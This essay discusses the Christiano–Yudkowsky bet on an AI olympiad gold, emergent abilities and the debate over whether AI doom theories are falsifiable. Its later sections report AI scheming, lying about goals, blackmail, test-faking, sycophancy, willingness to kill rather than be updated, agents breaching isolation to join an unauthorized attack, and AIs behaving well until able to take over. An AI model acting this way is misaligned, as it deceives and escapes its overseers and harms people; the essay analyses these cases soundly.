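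By 2025, traders on the prediction site Manifold were arguing about the difference on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. One trader thought a gold score on the 2024 problems should count if the AI had never seen those problems. Christiano answered that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky wrote on the same page that he expected he and Christiano would work out how their debate had settled.

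Shortly before the contest, Christiano posted fuller rules there. The developers had to write the software, assemble the computers and choose their settings beforehand. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours, and only complete solutions would count. A company could not try a hundred systems and report the one that succeeded. Christiano thought he would have given a 10% chance to the looser version, in which an AI had until the end of the year to solve the 2025 problems. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, "we just weren't predicting the same event."

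### What a gold would be worth

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a figure above 16%. When Yudkowsky did not, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. Christiano's own forecast was 8%, so a gold has a likelihood ratio of 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky, which is one bit of evidence. If there is no gold, the ratio is 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 for Christiano, which is 0.13 bits. On the looser wording, Christiano's forecast was 10% and a gold would have been worth 0.68 bits, so the disputed deadline changed the value of a gold as evidence by about a third of a bit.

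Yudkowsky stood to gain more than seven times as much as Christiano, but both men thought Christiano would probably win. If 8% was the right probability, Christiano's average gain from such a bet was only 0.04 bits. He would have needed about 160 separate bets like it to shift the odds by a factor of 100.

Christiano originally wrote that if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought 1.05 times as much was more sensible, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to compare the two men's models of AI.

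He wrote that a gold might raise his own probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Combined with his 8% for a gold, the takeoff figures imply that he gave a gold about a 13% chance if takeoff was going to be fast and about 6% if it was going to be slow. They also imply that four years without a gold should have lowered his probability of a fast takeoff only from 30% to about 28%.

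Moving from 30% to 50% seems a larger change than his own theory supports. He explained that a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit takeoff, rather than gradual growth in model size. But in the same post he acknowledged that the bet was a weak test, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and little economic importance, and so few people had invested in it that a surprise there would be weak evidence about crowded fields. Theorem proving sounds like the kind of neglected field he had used to explain the jump in Go, which had changed his mind much less. He added that if an AI won gold in only some of the years, and without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would change his mind in the same direction but by less.

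### July 2025

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, but some of the problems took days. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems. Both models scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects the companies' statements. OpenAI ran its own test in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and three former medalists graded the proofs. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. Google had given its model a collection of solutions to earlier problems and some general hints.

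The mathematician Terence Tao warned against readily comparing AI results with those of the student contestants. If a team leader lets six contestants work together, submits only their best solutions, or quietly withdraws them when they fail, the same students can go from missing a bronze to reliably earning a gold. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been made public before the contest. His warning applies more to OpenAI, which graded its own model, but Google's result was enough to settle the bet.

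Both announcements came within a week of the contest, and both reported complete solutions within the time limit. They therefore met Christiano's stricter wording, so Yudkowsky won his bit and the disagreement about the end of 2025 no longer mattered. A commenter under the original post reported that the Manifold market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming."

In another market, the outcome could still depend on the wording of the bet. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* lists trades in that market, which depended on whether the Grand Challenge or a separate prize, the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, showed that an AI had won. Some traders paid a tenth of a cent for a share that would pay a dollar on "yes."

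Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem held up better than his 8% forecast for a gold medal. Epoch AI (2025), a research organization that tracks AI progress, pointed out before the 2025 contest that problem 6 in 2024 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Christiano's rule therefore selected problem 3 as the hardest. AlphaProof failed to solve it, but did solve problem 6, which almost no student managed. Without the rule's exception for algebra, Christiano would have had to argue about whether AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 counted, since it broke the time limit.

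In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so under the rule, problem 6 counted as the hardest. Neither gold-winning model solved it. Christiano gains no points against Yudkowsky for this, because Yudkowsky had not stated a probability for the hardest problem. Against a rival who had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only 0.06 bits.

His view of which problems would be hard also held up fairly well. He had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and he had worried that a theorem prover would solve enough of the others to win gold. In 2022 another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, wrote that an AI given a set of problems like the one in 2015 might score 35 without being able to make any progress on the combinatorics problem at the end. Three years later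 two AIs did this, although they were general language models and the commenter had imagined a specialized solver.

### Continuity or speed

The probability of a gold by 2025 depends mostly on how fast AI improves at mathematics. Someone could expect smooth progress fast enough to make a gold likely, while a forecaster who expected fifteen years of slow progress before a sudden takeoff in 2040 might give it 2%. One commenter in 2022 took Yudkowsky's side of the bet, probably for different reasons, and thought most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%.

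Christiano also explained his mistake in terms of difficulty and speed. He thought he had overestimated how hard a task in his own field would be, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they differed most. He had made and then corrected much of that error within one week in 2021, without seeing any new AI. But he also said that public progress in mathematics since then had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

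The path to the medal is better evidence about continuity than the date. A year before the gold, an AI that needed far more time earned a silver, which fits Christiano's claim that a worse version usually comes first. Alexander Wei of OpenAI described the progress as a series of tests, ordered by how long a problem takes a top human. Language models had gone from problems that take about 0.1 minutes to 1 minute, then 10, then the olympiad's 100. David White, who considers himself a professional mathematician, compared the result with a graph by METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. He thought AI had become able to solve problems of an hour and a half "right on time."

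By that measure the gold continued a trend, even though Christiano had given it an 8% chance. Yudkowsky could object that people had again found a straight line after the surprise. White at least used a graph that someone else had drawn for another purpose, but he had not used it to forecast the gold.

About three weeks after the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the result showed little even about how far AI's abilities had advanced. The argument uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who gave the five problems that the models solved ratings between 5 and 25, and the sixth a rating of 50. An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Only one other contest since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below.

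AI had already solved harder problems than the ones it solved at the 2025 olympiad. Google's Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model that reasons for longer, had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty from the American olympiad in May, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. An AI that could solve problems up to a rating anywhere between 25 and 50 would have scored the same 35 points in 2025, so the score doesn't show whether the advance was small or fairly large. The failure on problem 6 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

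Epoch AI found one real advance in reliability. Each model had a single submission and produced five proofs without a logical gap. No language model had initially done well on the American olympiad in March. OpenAI researchers stressed that their model used new general techniques and was not built for the international olympiad. Noam Brown said the result had surprised many of his colleagues.

Epoch AI seems right that the problems required no new kind of mathematical idea. But the difference between an AI that often finds a proof and one that nearly always writes it correctly may matter a great deal to anyone who has to use the proof. Other companies also caught up quickly. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that basically every frontier model had reached gold on the most recent olympiad.

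### How a pass mark turns a slope into a step

Gains in reliability can look abrupt when a contest has a pass mark. Suppose an AI solves each of six problems with the same probability *q*, and success on one tells nothing about success on the others. If gold requires at least five solutions, the chance of gold is

6*q*⁵(1 − *q*) + *q*⁶

The first part is the chance of solving exactly five, and the second is the chance of solving all six.

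| Chance of solving each problem | Average number solved | Chance of five or more | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

If *q* rises by 0.2 every year, the average number of solutions rises by 1.2 a year, but the chance of gold stays near zero for the first two years and then rises sharply. Someone who reads only the medal table would see an AI go from being unable to win gold to nearly always winning it two years later.

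Real olympiad problems differ in difficulty, which can make the chance of gold rise more steeply as models improve. In 2025 neither model could solve the sixth problem, so each had to solve all five of the others to win gold. If a model has probability *q* of solving each of the five, its chance of solving them all is *q*⁵, which is 0.03 at *q* = 0.5, 0.17 at 0.7 and 0.59 at 0.9. To have a 90% chance of gold, it needs to solve each one about 98% of the time.

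The cutoff also changes from year to year with the students' scores, which is why Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric". In three of the ten years before the 2025 contest, four complete solutions were enough for gold. AlphaProof's 28 points in 2024 would have reached the cutoff in any of those years, so the same score could earn silver or gold depending on the year. Christiano estimated that solving the types of problem AlphaProof could solve would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. His bet therefore depended partly on how well several hundred students scored, which has nothing to do with takeoff.

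### Emergent abilities

Researchers had been arguing about the same effect in language models since 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences. In their typical case, a model gets a few worked examples in its prompt and then attempts the task. Models up to some size do no better than guessing, and larger ones do far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and some kinds of translation and programming among the emergent abilities.

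Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. An exact-match test gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has five tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) and the model gets each one right with probability *q*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁵. This is the same formula as for the five olympiad problems, and it produces the same late, steep rise. When Schaeffer and his colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to each correct token, they found mostly smooth curves.

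*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, puts the point more generally. Let a model's hidden score on a task be

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

where *s* is its size and *a* and *b* are constants. Each tenfold increase in size then adds the same amount to the score. If the test reports only whether *z* is above some pass mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size, although nothing unusual happened to the model there.

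Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real, and later researchers have looked for them. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appear only once a model's pre-training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls below a threshold. They found that this threshold remains when the abilities are measured continuously. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including average word length and vocabulary use.

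These findings count against the claim that every jump comes from the scoring, but they give the threshold view only modest support, because changes in a small model's vocabulary are very different from a sudden change in AI's effect on the world. A tipping point in loss could also serve as a precursor, since developers can measure a model's loss as they train it. However, developers would have to know the level in advance, and so far researchers have found such levels by studying models above and below them.

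Other work suggests that some of the supposedly new abilities are combinations of old ones. Lu and colleagues, also quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, attributed these abilities to memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a claim of emergence as stronger if the jump still appears when researchers change the measure, test questions and prompt, and if they can find a mechanism for it.

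Someone who understands these effects could choose a test that his side is likely to win. If he expects breaks, he can propose exact-match scores on long answers, which may jump while the underlying skill grows evenly. If he expects continuity, he can propose pre-training loss, which may fall smoothly while a useful ability appears between one model and the next. Choosing the measure beforehand, as Christiano wanted, prevents people from picking a curve to fit the result, but they can still propose a measure that favors their side.

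Comparing probabilities helps more. Two forecasters who both expect *q* to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 should both expect the chance of gold to rise from 0.11 to 0.89. A gold medal then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between their views, however sudden it looks. They would learn something about continuity from a jump in *q* itself if one had thought that jump more likely than the other had.

The argument about scoring does not refute the threshold view, however, because that view concerns AI's effects, and some effects occur only once skill passes a threshold. A proof with one bad step proves nothing, for example, and the AI Yudkowsky imagined waits to act until it can hide everything. In such cases a smooth gain in skill can cause a sudden change, and choosing a better test would not remove it.

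Forecasters could have predicted an olympiad gold if they had known *q*, because they already knew that gold takes four or five solutions. We don't know the corresponding threshold for an AI that can take over the work of improving itself.

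## The charge that doom theories are unfalsifiable, 2024 to 2026

Some people are very confident about what would happen once AI had taken over that work. Several of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found. They think a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly everything, would probably kill everyone. Both sides call this outcome doom.

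Doom does not require a sudden jump. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who had posted the Penn Treebank graph in the argument over GPT-3, described how it could happen gradually. In his scenario, people hand over their work and then their power to AIs, whose values slowly drift until the AIs stop doing what people tell them. MIRI's version of doom includes the threshold view, and Barnett became one of its most persistent critics.

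### Barnett's comment of 2024

In 2024 MIRI announced how it planned to communicate with the public, and Barnett replied in the comments. He had the impression that several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI. His own estimate was below 20%.

Barnett summarized the MIRI researchers' argument in four steps. Somebody builds an AI that is a single agent with its own long-term values. It quickly improves itself until it can do almost anything physically possible. Its values have almost nothing to do with what its developers trained it to value, so it kills everyone. Barnett argued that anyone whose model supports such sweeping claims with high confidence should be able to use it to make novel predictions about the world before doom. As far as he knew, no major prediction of that kind that MIRI had made in twenty years had come true. He therefore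 doubted that its researchers had the special insight their confidence would require.

Barnett also relied on a prior. He thought the history of technology made doom unlikely, so a purely theoretical argument would need to be strong to persuade him. Without that prior, his complaint would only be a reason not to change one's opinion.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, asked whether Barnett would say the same about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. Kokotajlo replied that he considered his views similar to MIRI's but less extreme. Barnett's complaint was therefore partly about how MIRI's researchers argued, since he exempted someone with related views for having published forecasts.

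Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had made predictions and got them wrong. According to this commenter, he had expected a small group to write a self-improving program, dismissed neural networks, and played down the importance of computing power. If his theory implied those predictions, it was falsifiable and has lost support. But they may have been only his opinions about how people would build AI, in which case their failure doesn't affect his claim about what a superintelligence would do. The more failed predictions a critic counts against the theory, the harder it is to argue that the theory predicted nothing.

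### Endpoints and paths

Barnett knew of one answer from Yudkowsky, that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. He called it a cop-out because forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they look. Several people replied that plenty of things work the way Yudkowsky described:

- Stockfish, a chess program, will beat any human, though no human can predict its moves.
- Chemists can often predict the stable end of a reaction more easily than its short-lived intermediate states.
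- An atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly have decayed after an hour, though nobody can say when.

These examples show that Barnett's general rule has exceptions. Other commenters offered cases in which people who know the outcome can also predict some of what comes before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will appear beforehand, even if she can't say what color it will be. Epidemiologists who expected COVID-19 to infect millions within five months also had figures for the second month. The commenter who gave these examples thought it reasonable to ask for some predictions about the years before doom that were specific to the theory, but not for arbitrary ones.

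The decaying atom actually belongs with the asteroid. Someone who knows its half-life is one minute also knows the probability that it has decayed by every earlier minute. The chance that it is still intact after *t* minutes is

2^(−*t*)

It falls to a half after one minute and to less than one in 10¹⁷ after an hour. The table compares this theory with a rival one that has a half-life of an hour.

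| Minutes | Chance of decay by then, one-minute half-life | Chance of decay by then, one-hour half-life | Likelihood ratio if it has decayed | Likelihood ratio if it is intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 44 to 1 for one minute | 2 to 1 for one hour |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.06 | 17 to 1 for one minute | 30 to 1 for one hour |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.11 | 9 to 1 for one minute | 912 to 1 for one hour |
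| 60 | nearly 1 | 0.50 | 2 to 1 for one minute | over 10¹⁷ to 1 for one hour |

Someone who checks only after an hour and finds that the atom has decayed learns very little about which half-life is right, and would have learned far more by finding it decayed after one minute. The endpoint is the easiest thing to predict, so predicting it correctly is weak evidence.

A theory of doom could take the same form. An 80% chance of doom over 75 years, spread as a constant yearly risk, is about 2.1% a year. Ten years without doom would then favor a rival estimate of 20% by only about 1.2 to 1. MIRI's claim is different because the danger begins when someone builds a superintelligence. Survival until then is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it does not test the claim.

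That makes chess the better analogy, since there is no sign of the result before the game begins. But people trust Stockfish to win because it has already won many games, whereas no superintelligence has ever played. Barnett also asked what the game was supposed to be. Chess has two players, fixed rules and one winner. He saw no reason to treat all humans as one player and all AIs as the other, or to assume that an AI would want to win in a way that kills anyone. He accepted the chemistry example and said that chemists had strong evidence that reactions settle. But he had seen no comparable argument that the world after AGI would settle into one predictable state whatever path led there, let alone a state without people.

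The analogy of a lottery supports Yudkowsky better than any of these. Someone who can't predict how the balls will move can still be nearly certain that a given ticket will lose, because almost every possible draw is a losing one. Yudkowsky reasons similarly about an AI's goals, because he thinks most possible goals would leave no room for people. But the lottery argument depends on all draws being about equally likely, and developers do not pick an AI's goals at random. How closely training ties an AI's goals to what its developers want is an empirical question that people can study in existing AI systems.

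Some endpoint claims need much less support. One commenter mentioned Leonardo da Vinci, who guessed from watching birds that people would be able to fly. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to putting the probability of doom above 80%.

### Kokotajlo's argument that falsifiability is symmetric

Barnett and Kokotajlo later talked in person, and Kokotajlo posted a summary of his position. He thinks it is improper to call a single theory unfalsifiable by itself. In his view, calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as a rival, so the rival is equally unfalsifiable. He thinks Barnett should have said that MIRI's theories and the less gloomy ones make the same predictions until it is basically too late. That would be unfortunate for everybody, but it would not make MIRI's theories less plausible.

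In a related exchange, somebody compared the dispute to a dog sitting in a burning room. People who say the dog will die have also predicted that the room will get hotter and brighter. Those predictions distinguish them from anyone who expected the fire to go out, but not from someone who agrees that the fire will grow but thinks the dog will survive. Kokotajlo similarly complained that most people had once denied that AGI was coming at all, and that when it began to look likely, they accepted that part and called the rest of the theory unfalsifiable.

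Martin Randall, another commenter, disagreed about symmetry. He compared the theory that Jesus will come again with the theory that he will not. If Jesus comes tomorrow, the second theory is refuted, but if he does not, neither is, so only the second theory can be refuted within a limited period. Kokotajlo replied that a believer must assign some small probability to a return tomorrow, so every day without one is slight evidence against the belief.

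Likelihood ratios show that each of them is partly right. Suppose a believer puts the chance of a return in any given year at one in a thousand, and a skeptic puts it at one in a billion. A return would favor the believer by a million to one, while a century without one would favor the skeptic by about 1.1 to 1. As Kokotajlo says, any observation that can separate two theories puts both at risk. But one theory may have much more to lose than the other in a given period, and Randall's use of the word draws attention to that. He suggested calling theories that agree on every observation "indistinguishable," which would have avoided much of the argument.

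Randall also checked the predictions in MIRI's first blog post, from 2007. It claimed that an AI can make money, be charismatic and prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He thought these claims had aged very well, though they were not widely accepted in 2007. But the claims had no dates attached, so AIs that couldn't do these things would not have refuted them. For example, the claim about charisma could still have been true if the Claude of 2025 had had none.

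The main claim of MIRI's leaders is bolder than these. They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence by current methods, everyone will die. One such superintelligence that left people alive for a century would contradict this, so the claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense. But testing it would require building a superintelligence and risking everyone's death.

Kokotajlo thinks talk of falsifiability is also useful for judging people. In his view, the forecasters who deserve trust look for disagreements and bet on them, whereas fortune-tellers and pundits avoid saying anything their listeners don't already expect. By that standard he rated MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worry about AI, and he said he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. This seems the more useful form of Barnett's charge, because it gives readers a reason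 not to rely on MIRI's authority but still lets them weigh its arguments separately.

### What can raise or lower confidence

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, made a different objection in the same discussion. He argued that MIRI's researchers seemed to have become more confident over the years. If observations caused this, those observations must have been more likely if the researchers were right. Different observations would then have made them less confident, so their theory was falsifiable all along. Turner said that people sympathetic to MIRI usually denied this.

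He was relying on a rule called conservation of expected evidence, which Yudkowsky himself explained to his readers in 2007. It follows from the laws of probability. If *H* is a hypothesis and *E* is something one might observe, then

P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* given not *E*)

A person's present credence is therefore the average of the credences she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If an alarming discovery would raise her credence in doom, then not finding it has to lower her credence. Suppose she gives doom 60% and thinks there is a 30% chance of a discovery that would raise her to 80%. If the discovery doesn't happen, she has to drop to about 51%.

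One reply was that people also learn by thinking, as when a mathematician discovers something without making new observations. The commenter who said this works on a heavily empirical team but accepts theoretical reasoning as a method. Another sympathizer said he had updated his view because other people kept giving bad reasons for their optimism and their alignment plans had visible flaws. His view led him to predict that there would still be no clear theory of alignment and that weakly supported consensus views would persist. These do count as predictions, but many people who do not expect doom would make them too, and it would be hard to get two sides to agree on whether an argument was weak.

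Turner's rule also restricts the critics, who can't say both that the theory predicts nothing and that the evidence counts against it.

### Claims that nobody can test in practice

Vojtěch Kovařík, an AI safety researcher, asked for examples of true theories that people in some situation could not have tested. His own example was Newton's gravity, for people who have spent their lives in an underground bunker with no special equipment. Objects around them fall down and never visibly attract each other. The theory that things just fall is simpler and fits everything they see. Someone else suggested astronomers about 100 billion years from now. By then distant galaxies will have faded from view, and the evidence will suggest that the universe contains only one galaxy.

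A commenter replied that when nobody can test a claim in practice, this shows only that the claim is hard to check, and that people should be suspicious of high confidence in such a claim. Kovařík agreed, and rephrased his question to ask when it is a mistake to count untestability as evidence against a claim. He thought counting it that way often made sense as a defense against conspiracy theories and motivated reasoning, but that many scientists took it too far.

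Bayes' theorem suggests that untestability counts against a claim if the claim is more likely to be untestable when it is false. This applies to conspiracy theories, because believers tend to drop the testable versions when they are refuted and keep the untestable ones. It doesn't apply in the bunker, where the walls would prevent people from testing Newton's theory whether or not he was right. The central claim about superintelligence is mostly like the bunker case, since nobody has built a superintelligence and that would be so whichever theory is right. But developers train AIs all the time, so claims about how training shapes an AI's goals can be tested, and Kovařík's examples don't excuse leaving them untested.

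### The essay against Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacked it that November. The three open by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a financial interest in the answer. However, Barnett had made the main argument before the company existed, so this interest does not explain where the argument came from. Nor does it settle whether the argument is right.

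They ask for a theory of deep learning, the method behind current AI, that makes testable predictions about systems that come before superintelligence. They say it would be unreasonable to ask for a superintelligence that has already turned on people, but they call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it only makes predictions about future superintelligences. This is a better version of the testability demand than asking for forecasts of world output or chip prices, because it concerns how training produces goals, which is the step in MIRI's argument that current systems could shed light on.

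Yudkowsky and Soares do offer human evolution as a past case. Natural selection favored people who had more children, yet people invented birth control and had smaller families. Barnett and his colleagues think the comparison fails. Evolution can act only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every connection in it. They think this training more closely resembles the way a child learns from the people around it, and that a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too. The objection is serious and leaves the book more dependent on evidence from AI itself.

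The essay's authors found that evidence in the book's online supplement. One page of it, *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists six kinds of case:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed, lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine of ten models showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than accept an update.
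- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests.
- Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, turned antisemitic and called itself MechaHitler.
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Several chatbots fed users' delusions, in some cases with psychosis or suicide attempts.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that these cases look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and unlike what one would expect if it were easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behavior in every case is distinctly human, and they think it fits a "human drives" theory better. They add that such behavior is rare.

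S.K. disputes this reading in *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, a point-by-point reply. S.K. argues that hardly any human would start playing Hitler after one instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which is reportedly what led Grok to do so. S.K. also points to an unexplained preoccupation with spirals in one version of ChatGPT and some Claude models, which doesn't look like an ordinary human motive. Even if AIs did have human drives, S.K. argues, aligning them might be no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis.

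Commenters made a similar point when the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of them called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous.

The two sides are judging the list against different rival theories. The cases are real evidence against the theory that niceness is easy, since that theory gives them a low probability. They are weak evidence against the theory that AIs pick up human faults from human writing, because it also predicts flattery, cheating and bigotry. The spirals might favor alien drives, but they are one oddity picked out afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares assembled the list once the cases were known, so it shows that their theory can accommodate what happened, but a looser theory could too.

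### Friendly behavior as evidence

The essay also argues that although millions of people use AI every day, putting it in new situations, and developers give it new tools, people rarely if ever catch an AI plotting to kill everyone. Its authors think the book's theory "would most naturally predict" such plots. This is hard to reconcile with their title, because the absence of plots counts against the theory only if the theory predicts them by now, which would make it falsifiable. They could answer, as they suggest, that Yudkowsky and Soares change the theory's predictions to suit the evidence. But then their charge would be Lakatos's complaint that a theory has been patched after its predictions failed, and they would need to quote the earlier predictions.

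Barnett and his colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate either language models or how easy it would be to make today's AIs friendly. But by the standard Barnett applied to GPT-3 in 2021, he and his colleagues need to point to a forecast that failed, not just an omission.

On another page of the supplement, *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect friendly behavior at this stage. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may care about the barn, smooth movements of its arm, or approving looks. Any of these drives would produce a red barn in training, but the AI's behavior in other conditions depends on which ones it has. On their theory, companies have trained AIs to act like "friendly corporate drones," and the AIs mostly do so, with some odd behavior in edge cases. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the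 odd behavior to become more prominent as AIs get smarter and gain more control over their surroundings.

People should therefore look at edge cases. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to an AI's assurances that it is friendly, because its developers trained it until it said so. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they add that an AI that acts nice 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. Their reasoning is sound, because if we would expect polite answers under both theories, the likelihood ratio is about 1. Misbehavior that persists despite training against it is much more likely to distinguish the theories.

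Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could say the same of a coworker who brings cookies to the office. He may be generous, or he may be planning to poison everyone. They think the second idea is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. But cookies are likely on either theory, so they hardly change the odds. The plot is implausible because of long experience with coworkers, whereas the prior probability that an AI is plotting is itself in dispute. A good record is also weaker evidence when the worst behavior would come only at the end, as in a Ponzi scheme, which can pay investors reliably until it collapses.

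S.K. argues that an AI that could neither survive without people nor defeat them would gain nothing by trying to defeat them. If so, we can learn almost nothing from the absence of attempts so far. But a defender of doom theories who accepts this can no longer dismiss optimists for lacking evidence, because the same argument explains why the absence of attempts wouldn't give either side any.

The supplement weakens its own evidence in a similar way. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from today's models may not carry over to a superintelligence, because AIs might modify themselves or a new breakthrough might produce AIs quite unlike current ones. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to the blackmail and cheating as much as to the politeness.

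Even so, the two sides disagree about something measurable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect strange behavior to grow as AIs become smarter and freer. Barnett and his colleagues say that language models became "dramatically more controllable" between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw problems and fixed them. The supplement quotes one result that runs against steady improvement. Anthropic found that extreme actions such as blackmail were rare in the final Claude Opus 4 but more common than in its earlier models. One comparison within one company's models can't establish a trend, especially as Yudkowsky and Soares say that only Anthropic was setting up such tests. More measurements of this sort would bear on the dispute, but neither side put a number on what it expected.

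Some defenders reject the demand for this kind of evidence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that if he could think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that was already a reason to worry about later AIs that could think of it too. He complained that when researchers produce deception in a laboratory, critics dismiss the setting as artificial. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* takes a middle position. It accepts that arguments for likely catastrophe are unfalsifiable and have little empirical support, but denies that this makes them wrong. It attributes much of the disagreement to people's priors and to whether they give more weight to theory or to observation. It is still optimistic that developers will solve alignment by improving the technology step by step.

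### Before and after

The central difficulty in the book is the gap between "before," when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist changes to its goals, and "after," when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first try after it.

Barnett and colleagues defend the continuity view directly and see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They argue that most technologies develop in increments, and that there are many degrees between a powerless agent and one that can take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not wipe out humanity. They expect AIs to pass through this middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, while people find and correct problems. They say the same would be true of a program to genetically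 engineer ever smarter humans.

Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to answer this in advance with a story about dragons. In the story, people enslave young dragons, and how fast the dragons grow makes little difference because, once grown, they will together roast their owners. Barnett and his colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

The objection is fair, but the dragon example separates two ideas that the essay treats as one. Even if AI's power grows smoothly, there will be a first moment when an attempt to take over would succeed. Gradual growth gives people more time and more examples, but this helps only if what they learn from weaker AIs still holds for stronger ones, which may have reason to behave well until they can take over. The essay gives good grounds for expecting intermediate AIs, but much weaker grounds for expecting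 their behavior to show how their successors will act.

The essay also gives no dates for its own forecast. It doesn't specify how many years the middle range should last or what would count as a failure to correct a problem. A Lawfare reviewer wrote that the book leaves three questions open, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI, and the essay doesn't answer that one either.

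### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which AI agents had taken unauthorized actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) examines one from July, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined an attack that broke into another company's systems during a security test. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

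Yudkowsky and Soares can point to their general statement, made before the attack, that odd behavior would become more prominent as AIs got smarter and could do more. The attack fits that statement better than the essay's account of models becoming steadily more controllable. Neither side published a probability for such an incident. To use invented figures, if a supporter of the book had given it a 40% chance within a year and a supporter of the essay 20%, the attack would have been one bit of evidence for the book.

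Barnett and his colleagues had also written that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems. One of their two examples was reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Agents attacking a company to learn about a scoring system is a similar but much more serious case. METR's account of the agents' motive gives no sign of a hidden plan against humanity. The motive also doesn't require human drives, since few people would break into a company for that reason, so the case doesn't count against "alien drives" either.

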